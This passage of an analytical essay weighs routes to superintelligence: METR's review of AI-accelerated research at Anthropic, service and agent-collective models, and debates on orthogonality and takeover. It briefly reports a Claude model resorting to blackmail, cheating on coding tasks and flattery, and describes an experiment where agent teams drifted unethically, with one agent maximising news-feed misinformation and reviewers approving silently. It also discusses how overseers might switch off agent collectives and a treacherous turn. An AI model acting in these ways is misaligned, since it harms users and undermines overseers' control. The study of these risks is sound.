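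The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the test tasks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Ord's objection about scales therefore has practical consequences, since progress across the same models may have sped up nearly threefold or hardly at all, depending on how the index spaces them.

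The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more reasons METR gave why the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress may be faster than on other tasks, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

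Other evidence makes a real acceleration more likely. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. That is a 1.75-fold increase in pace, close to METR's estimate, although it also comes mostly from well-specified tasks. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a gain in one person's productivity need not speed up the whole company.

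METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that share means AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives about 1.2 and 2.6. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, so the 80 per cent is an informed judgement that is little more precise than "most of it".

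AI mainly helps people do the research. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since a good description of what drives the loop would help others build one. But the redactions mean that outsiders can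 check only the index, which is the weaker part of METR's case, and have to trust METR on the rest.

METR disclosed some possible pressures on its judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions might reduce its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and improving capabilities.

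The episode also shows how hard it is to set a tripwire on the speed of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty range for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3, so a limit set at a doubling could easily trigger too early or too late.

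### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain from better tools or the start of a continuing acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would make as much progress each year as it used to make in 1.9 years. If the pace instead climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate over the first year, the average for that year would also be 1.9. But if the climb continued, the second year would bring 3.7 years of progress at the old pace. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from one year of noisy scores.

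Including the newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more likely. From the public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models don't show that the pace is still rising.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, an acceleration sustains itself when xy > β, where xy is the strength of the loop and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call its numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain part is y, the effect of more capable AI on the speed of algorithmic progress. The note lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing power for experiments. The two authors don't find the evidence for any of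 them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If β is 1, a loop at the threshold doubles the speed of research each time algorithms become twice as efficient, which just offsets the growing difficulty. If Naam's shortfall is applied to the product xy, a loop with a fifth of the required strength raises the speed by only 15 per cent, and one with a tenth by 7 per cent.

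METR's result is compatible with Naam's estimate, because a loop well below the threshold can still double the pace of progress for a time, as long as the company keeps hiring, buying computers and giving its staff better tools. The acceleration would fade once those inputs stopped growing fast enough. To estimate xy from Anthropic's record, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of growth in staff and computing power, and allow for ideas getting harder to find. Most of the data they would need are redacted. Even a good estimate could soon be out of date, since y should rise as AI takes over tasks that now delay the others.

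METR's finding on training compute makes a software intelligence explosion somewhat more plausible, because it means progress can speed up without training runs growing faster than before. But it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because training runs may have kept growing at their usual rate and the finding doesn't cover the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

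The dispute over substitution that Whitfill and Wu could not settle with public data therefore remains open. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. Anthropic does report that human code review is a bottleneck, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

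The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also provides a little evidence on generation time. It reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, or about one every month or two. This doesn't establish a generation time of a month or two, because training runs can overlap, and a model finished in September may build very little on one finished in August.

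### Observed, extrapolated and untested links

The measurements support the early links of the AI route much better than the later ones.

| Link | Status | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code and runs experiments with a set goal | Observed | Anthropic's code records and tests |
| This help makes models improve faster | Observed at one company, with the size uncertain | METR's estimate of about twofold, mostly due to AI |
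| Better models keep raising the pace | Extrapolated | No public measurement of xy; Naam puts the loop far below the threshold |
| AI chooses the research questions and builds its successor without people | Extrapolated | Gains on narrow tests of judgement; both papers in the shadow evaluations failed |
| The loop continues until AI greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | Untested | The tests cover mainly well-specified tasks |

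The second link is the most important advance on what Bostrom or Chalmers could offer, because it is the first direct evidence that AI speeds up the development of better AI. But it depends on one company and on evidence the public cannot see.

Forecasts of full automation rely on the third and fourth links. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that AI will take over the remaining work at the same rate as the work it already does. The assumption may be right, since AI has repeatedly learned skills that once seemed out of reach, and Anthropic suggests that research judgement might be another. But automatic checks made progress in coding so fast, and developers have the fewest of them for choosing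 research questions.

The last link would be hard to test even with complete access to a laboratory. The capabilities index measures whether each model beats the previous one on tasks that people know how to grade, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on a growing number of them. A superintelligence would also have to outperform people in fields where experts disagree about the right answer or must wait years to learn it.

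## Could superintelligence arise without a single self-improving system?

The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic came from people working with many AI programs, rather than from one program redesigning itself. Some researchers expect this to remain true until superintelligence is reached. They think no single system would have to be superintelligent, because many systems would have that capability together by dividing up the work. Bostrom allowed for this with his idea of collective superintelligence, though his arguments about control mostly concern one agent with its own goals.

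### Comprehensive AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gives the most detailed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI systems by the services they provide and leaves open what kind of mind they might have. A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. For example, a translation system takes in one text, returns another and stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to do this extremely well, but it would not need any plans for the world.

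Drexler uses "comprehensive AI services" to mean a set of services that covers every task, including developing new services. If a client wants something that no existing system can do, development services design, train and test one that can. The set as a whole is therefore general, even if no single system is.

Recursive improvement likewise doesn't require a single system that improves itself. Drexler makes this point in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, when he asks of self-improvement, "where is the self?" AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these.

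Drexler thinks this changes the safety problem because instrumental convergence depends on open-ended goals. A system that has to deliver a translation by noon on a fixed budget has no use for ever more resources, and training it to be efficient penalises any computing it uses for other things. He even cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in support, since it allows a highly intelligent system to have a small, bounded goal. Developers can also freeze each version before release, restrict the information each component receives, and have systems criticise one another. The harder question is then what people choose to do with AI.

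This route shares its central loop with the growth models. Drexler names the tasks but gives no rates, and whether the loop accelerates still depends on the returns to research effort and on how long each generation takes. His account also requires that development services can build a good system for any task, including tasks where success is hard to measure. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

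Drexler expected developers to get broad abilities by combining focused systems, and found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. Developers have instead put conversation, programming and much else into single general-purpose models. By 2025 Drexler was writing in *AI Prospects* that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", so a general model can be one component among many. This keeps the architecture but weakens the safety argument, because a general model inside a translation service has many abilities that translation does not require.

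### A patchwork of agents

Drexler mostly describes systems that developers build on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a collective that nobody planned. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Its "patchwork" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

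A group of agents could gain general ability through division of labour and exchange. An agent that lacks a skill or a tool can delegate part of the job to an agent that has it, or buy the service. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and call on tools and each other. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, which encourages specialisation. If connecting agents stays costly, the network will remain sparse. If it becomes nearly free, general ability could build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing the work.

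*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies markets of AI agents by whether someone designed them and by how easily activity inside them affects the human economy. A market that nobody designed and that is fully open to the human economy amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy, which is the default.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a sign of patchwork AGI that researchers could measure: the network would routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. But nobody has worked out how capability should grow with the number of agents or the connections between them, so this route only partly meets the standard of mechanism. It also leads only to roughly human-level generality. On how a network might get from there to superintelligence, Tomašev and colleagues offer little more than a remark that its components and structure might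 be repeatedly optimised.

### Intelligence as a social process

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the idea of one mind bootstrapping itself almost certainly wrong. They think intelligence has always come from interaction between different points of view, and give language, writing and bureaucracy as historical examples. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and in their view the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

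The three see debate as the main mechanism. They cite their own study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which found that the models produce something like an argument between several speakers who question and check each other. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate. The three imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, splits into copies, gives each copy a part and recombines the results. Any copy that gets stuck could split again.

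They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the appearance of a new social unit of thought, as happened with language, not years of progress shrinking to months. They give no rate or unit of progress, so their argument shows at most that superintelligence could arise this way. The DeepSeek result also poses a problem for them, because a debate inside one model takes place in a single neural network that one developer trained. This suggests that a single system can reproduce some of the benefits of a group.

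### A superhuman whole with ordinary parts

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of AI agents dividing up the work of producing a financial report. Agent A assigns the work, B finds news and company filings, C extracts the figures, and D writes and runs code to analyse them. None of the agents could produce the report alone, but a human analyst could. On a larger job, the same arrangement could become superhuman.

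Suppose a client wants to know which of 10,000 companies rely on the same few suppliers. Tracing one company's suppliers takes a skilled analyst a day and involves 200 steps, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each. The analyst has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting a whole trace right.

Now give the work to teams of B, C and D, each exactly as slow and as fallible as the analyst. Three teams trace every company separately, and A, a simple program, takes the majority answer at each step. A step goes wrong only if at least two teams make a mistake there:

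3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of a perfect trace rises to 0.9997²⁰⁰, or about 94 per cent. With 30,000 teams working in parallel, the client has all 10,000 traces after one day, and an ordinary database search then finds the shared suppliers. The analyst would take 40 years to do the same job, and the answer would be much worse.

An organisation with 30,000 spare analysts could match this, so the agents' advantage is that software is cheap to copy. The result is also superhuman at only one task, which divides neatly into steps. It depends, too, on the teams making different mistakes. If all three share a fifth of their mistakes, as copies of the same model could well do, the chance of a perfect trace falls to about 64 per cent.

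### What would an overseer control?

Suppose the client wants the list in order to choose which small supplier to shut down for the greatest damage. Every agent would pass a test of its own conduct, since all it does is find, copy or compare public figures. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. What an overseer has to act on depends on the arrangement:

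| | One system | Agents with a coordinator | Open market of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The model and its behaviour | The request, the plan and the combined result | Patterns of trade and communication |
| Switch off | The computers that run it | The coordinator and every task it has delegated | Payments, identities or channels |
| Align | Its goals | Its instructions and the client's purpose | Rewards, penalties and owners' liability |

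Drexler suggests inspecting a system by watching which services it calls on. A system that organises food production would consult services for cooking and delivery, but a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins should raise an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for groups of agents that form stable, heavily used connections, and for sudden jumps in those groups' ability to solve problems.

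Switching off one team in the example achieves almost nothing, because two others are doing the same work. Switching off A ends the job, but in an open market another coordinator could take it over. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a record of all delegated tasks, so that an order to stop reaches every task. They also propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. A mild one would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often certain agents can act, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. A full pause would interrupt much legitimate work, so overseers might be slow to use it.

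Agent C has hardly anything to align beyond its accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on incentives. They would tie each agent to a legal owner, require a deposit that the owner forfeits if the agent does harm, and tax activity that imposes costs on others. Evans and colleagues prefer rules attached to roles, much as a court can function whoever the judge is. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

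Both proposals treat safety as a problem of governance. Tomašev and colleagues think a collective might be easier to govern than a single AGI, since overseers can read messages between agents more easily than they can interpret a neural network. That is plausible for a market designed with logged messages and controlled links to the outside, but much less plausible for an open market that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents could swamp human reviewers with requests, and that whoever captured the enforcement system could disable it or use it as a weapon.

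### Would competition favour unified agents?

An owner who wants money might rather tell one agent to earn it than manage a hundred services. Drexler accepts that people may well build such money-maximisers and that they are a particularly difficult case. Teams also have an inherent disadvantage, because their members have to compress what they know into messages, while an agent working alone has its whole history available.

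*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures, with matched tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, agents working independently did 70 per cent worse. Adding agents generally made results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems. Teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work.

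Very weak models do badly in teams too. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently got worse as agents were added. Teams of models about ten times larger improved up to a point, then got sharply worse at reasoning tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that teams help most when the model can cooperate but can't do the task well alone.

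Single agents are also getting better at imitating teams. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent with a library of skills came close to a team's performance at much lower cost, until the library held too many similar skills for it to choose between. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested customer-service tasks and found that a single agent did better than a team at every level of capability. The single agent scored 13 and 22 points higher even in the two cases where it was weak enough that a team was expected to help. However, the team was at a disadvantage because its planner could not see the descriptions of the tools it was directing others to use.

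These results are strong evidence against the idea that capability rises automatically with the number of agents. They are weaker evidence about the most a collective could do, because comparisons at equal budgets test efficiency, and the main attraction of a collective is that it can use far more computing at once, as in the supplier example. The results also don't favour the kind of agent that worried Bostrom, since the single agents tested were ordinary models with tools and a fixed task, which Drexler would call services.

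He replies to the argument from competition that speed may force people to hand over tactical decisions, in a battle or a market, but that strategic decisions leave time to compare advice and are too important to give away. This seems right for governments and large companies, but weaker for someone who wants an income without making any decisions.

### Could someone assemble the services into an agent?

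Drexler concedes that anyone with access to services for planning, memory and software development could combine them into an agent with an open-ended goal. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, says that good services would make the agents easier to build, and expects someone to build them unless others actively prevent it.

Drexler replies that superintelligent services would come first, so people could use them to secure computers, monitor for dangerous projects and work on the control problem before facing a superintelligent agent. This is an advantage if defenders use the time well. But the defences would have to work almost everywhere, and one careless or malicious builder might be enough to test them. Drexler's model therefore postpones Bostrom's control problem and may provide better tools for solving it.

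### Drift without intent

A collective might also act against its builders' wishes even if no member has a harmful goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026) by giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. Ten were consulting tasks based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies, and two were programming tasks in which the business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

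With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on Anthropic's published principles for the model. On a seven-point ethics scale for the consulting jobs, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because they refused the job more often, but a difference of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

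The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical limits tended to disappear when nobody had written them into a task. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one programming run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation in a news feed. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced algorithm, yet approved the strategy without comment.

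This is a problem for Drexler's answer to the worry about collusion. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that critics, competitors and monitors with opposing roles would make it hard for AI systems to conspire. But in these experiments the reviewers failed to object even though the agents hadn't conspired. Drexler could fairly answer that the reviewers shared a goal with the agents they were reviewing, so they weren't the adversaries he has in mind.

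Real adversaries may be hard to arrange, though. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents copied from one model should coordinate well because they are less likely to have conflicting aims. But their similarity would also make them poor critics of each other, just as shared mistakes make the majority vote unreliable in the supplier example.

Drift is not inevitable. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in the consulting jobs and in a programming job about treating sepsis, but it stayed the same size in the news-feed job. The OpenAI models they tested showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams.

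Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a much larger version, where people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take the authority back. No step requires a hostile machine. They add that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The experiments with AI teams cannot show whether people are more likely to lose authority or keep it, because each run covered a single project, with no owner who might notice a bad result and reorganise the team before the next one.

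## Can the case for danger stand without a specified route?

No proposed route to superintelligence has evidence for every step yet, and the routes lead to very different systems, such as one program that rewrites itself or a market of many agents. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think this hardly matters. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting how it will get there.

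*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Someone playing against Stockfish could not predict its moves without being at least as good at chess as the program, but could easily predict that it would win. On its account, the same is true of an AI that acts in the world. As the AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

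People don't know how superintelligence might arise or how its arrival could lead to a catastrophe. The chess analogy is relevant only to the second question, because anyone playing Stockfish already has the program in front of them, and it makes no difference how its programmers built it. Whether superintelligence will arrive at all depends on separate arguments about growth and self-improvement.

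The book's main claim is conditional. Adler points out, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence won't kill anyone if AI progress stops short of it. Adler takes the book's question to be what would happen if developers built superintelligence with methods similar to today's. So even this argument assumes part of the route, the kind of training, though not the steps or the speed.

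### What chess players know

Chess players can predict that Stockfish will win because they have a huge record of games. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a forum post about an experiment with the game, gives a rating of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and about 3549 for Stockfish 14. Under the standard formula, a lead of 696 points means odds of about 55 to 1 (10^(696/400)). The figure is rough, since programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but it is based on measured results. There is no comparable rating for skill at taking over a country, so nobody can calculate the odds of a takeover in the same way.

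In chess, both players also start with equal forces. A beginner who knows the basic checkmates can beat Stockfish with a king and queen against a bare king, because no amount of skill can save the weaker side. A new superintelligence would start with whatever access its builders had given it, while people would own the factories, power stations and armies. One of the main things we need to know is how large an advantage in ability makes up for a given disadvantage in resources, and the chess analogy leaves this out. The size of that disadvantage depends on the route. In a market of agents that already runs much of the economy, the AI systems would control many of these resources before anyone noticed a contest.

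A superhuman player can still have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything. A human can easily see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. This is only modest comfort, because Stockfish still wins almost all its games against people.

The biggest difference concerns goals. Stockfish's programmers gave it the goal of winning, and in chess a win for one side is by definition a loss for the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what a mature AI will want. If so, the prediction that it will get what it wants isn't enough to show that people will lose. That conclusion also requires the premise that nearly everything it might want would be bad for them.

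"Losing" also covers several outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live all over the world in different circumstances and some might survive even an unprecedented disaster. An AI that reliably won every conflict with governments would make the loss of influence likely, but the claim that everyone would die needs further argument.

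Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers whether AI systems could defeat all of humanity, and puts off the question of what goals would lead them to try. Few things could end civilisation if they "tried", so people about to build one should want to know why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a good reason for caution, and it doesn't depend on any particular route. But it only shifts the burden of proof to the builders, and doesn't show how likely an attack is.

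### Should there be signs along the way?

Someone who expects Stockfish to win can usually also predict what will happen earlier in the game, for instance that it will have the better position by move 30. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no comparable predictions. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about existing systems, and that without them it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. The three run a company that works on automating jobs, and they write partly in reply to critics who say that this work will destroy the world.

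Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also behave in all these ways, and that the examples therefore don't support the theory that AI has alien drives.

The charge of unfalsifiability seems too strong. Cheating on a coding task is evidence that training can reward something other than what the developers wanted, whether or not the result looks human. Barnett and colleagues themselves count this kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks. But it is evidence about systems trained as they are today, so it supports a case for danger along one route and has little bearing on others, such as brain emulation.

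The two sides also disagree about whether people will have time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before the gap, and that the methods must then work the first time. Barnett and colleagues reply that this assumes a sudden jump. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see problems and correct them. They say developers did this while making language models more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

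Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy. If people tried to enslave a brood of unfriendly dragons, they argue, how quickly the dragons grew up would hardly matter, because the adult dragons would burn their owners either way. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons.

A slow takeoff would help more than the dragon story implies, though less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Developers could run more tests, on systems more like the final one. Some AI systems with harmful goals might also overestimate their strength and act too early, which would warn people. But the last safe test would be on a system too weak to win, and Bostrom's treacherous turn predicts that such a system would behave well. A slow takeoff would therefore make the problem less serious but would not remove it.

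### Premises about goals

The missing premise about an AI's goals comes from orthogonality and instrumental convergence, the two claims in Bostrom's argument that don't depend on how superintelligence arises. Orthogonality means that a very intelligent system could in principle have almost any final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes writers for defending it in that form and then using it as if it showed that harmful goals were likely. The criticism is fair, because judging how likely a harmful goal is requires knowing how the system gets its goals, and that differs by route. A brain emulation starts with the motives of the person scanned, while a language model learns from human writing and then from whatever its developers reward.

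*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls scenarios like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, highly unrealistic. In living things, intelligence and values evolved together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a reason to think an AI's origins will influence its goals, but only a weak reason to expect those goals to be kind, because tigers also evolved intelligence and values together and they kill other animals.

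The best-developed theory of extreme machine intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals either. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), a group largely at Google DeepMind, mainly study the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. They call the end point of machine intelligence Universal AI and describe it as well understood in theory. AIXI, the ideal agent in that theory, maximises whatever reward its designers specify. The theory therefore assumes orthogonality, and anyone who wants to know what a real system would pursue has to look at how people made it.

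The usual list of instrumentally convergent goals includes survival, self-improvement and "goal integrity" (keeping the final goal unchanged), as well as acquiring resources. Sienicki and Sienicki add that whether resources or continued operation are useful to a system depends on its objective and constraints, so not every capable AI must seek power. The premise is about agents with open-ended goals, as Drexler's translation service illustrates, and some routes may not produce such agents.

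Even goal integrity can fail when an AI has rivals. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor, which can read the maximiser's code, threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts the captor's goal. Giving in leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

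In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Häggström, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy use cases like this to separate two versions of orthogonality. The strong version holds that almost any intelligence and goal can go together in any environment. The weak version holds only that each pair is possible in some environment. The cases refute the strong version but not the weak one. They also show that a system's lasting goals may depend on whether the route leads to one superintelligence or to several.

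### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the case for danger has a logical flaw. They reduce it to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the meanings differ, the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens humanity doesn't follow.

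Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, whereas a general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that plays only chess is like the soldier, and it is harmless because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and notice, for instance, that it needs electricity. They ask why a system able to do that would not also reconsider whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

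Müller and Cannon apply this to an imaginary descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. On the usual account, the system can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The system can consider either thought, but it judges whether another goal is better by the standard of its current goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal. By the Go program's standard, the claim that other things matter more is false, so rejecting it doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

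This is a good answer for an agent with one fixed goal, because the line that seemed arbitrary separates the thoughts that help with the goal from those that don't. But Häggström admits that the reply is partly circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

They might not be if three claims in moral philosophy are all true: some things are objectively right or wrong, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover which, and the agent will then act on what it discovers. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that all three hold. Even if they do, safety isn't guaranteed. If the objectively right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than they do.

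A bigger gap in the reply is that real AI systems may not have a single fixed goal. Häggström doubts that people do. A system that learned from human writing might revise its aims much as people do, and an emulation very probably would. Following a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström considers whether goals might drift and settle at one of a limited number of resting points. If so, developers would have to start the system close to a good one. Where it starts depends on how they build it, so this possibility makes the route more important.

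Even if Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals, reflection need not lead to concern for people, as human history shows. Cannon's forum post about the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, gives the conclusion they are attacking as the claim that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence. To rule that out, they would have to show that reflection reliably makes intelligent agents benevolent, which they don't try to do. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage if people design or use it badly.

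### Decisive strategic advantage

Whether one actor could come to dominate the world depends much more directly on the route. If two projects improve along the same curve, the leader is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the follower, where the lead is the time between them and the doubling time is how long capability takes to double. The figures below are illustrative, since capability has no agreed unit.

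| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead | Advantage from a two-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| Half a month | 4,096 times | 2 times |

A six-month lead is a slight edge in a slow takeoff but could be overwhelming in a fast one. Nobody can tell from the measurements at Anthropic which row will apply. The last column shows what happens if rivals catch up quickly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued on a podcast that they will, because breakthroughs spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

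In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) took LeCun's argument from a large collection of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, using language models to break the guests' statements into premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the present state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about such things as how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, but the result suggests that the case for danger, as people argue it, relies heavily on beliefs about speed.

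LeCun's premise counts against domination by one project, but much less against danger from AI in general, since fast copying would also spread any flaw in the leading system. In a 2018 book chapter on "disjunctive" scenarios, any one of which would be enough for a catastrophe, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala argued that an AI would not need a decisive advantage to cause one. It would need only a "major" strategic advantage, enough to do enormous harm but not to rule the world.

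### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

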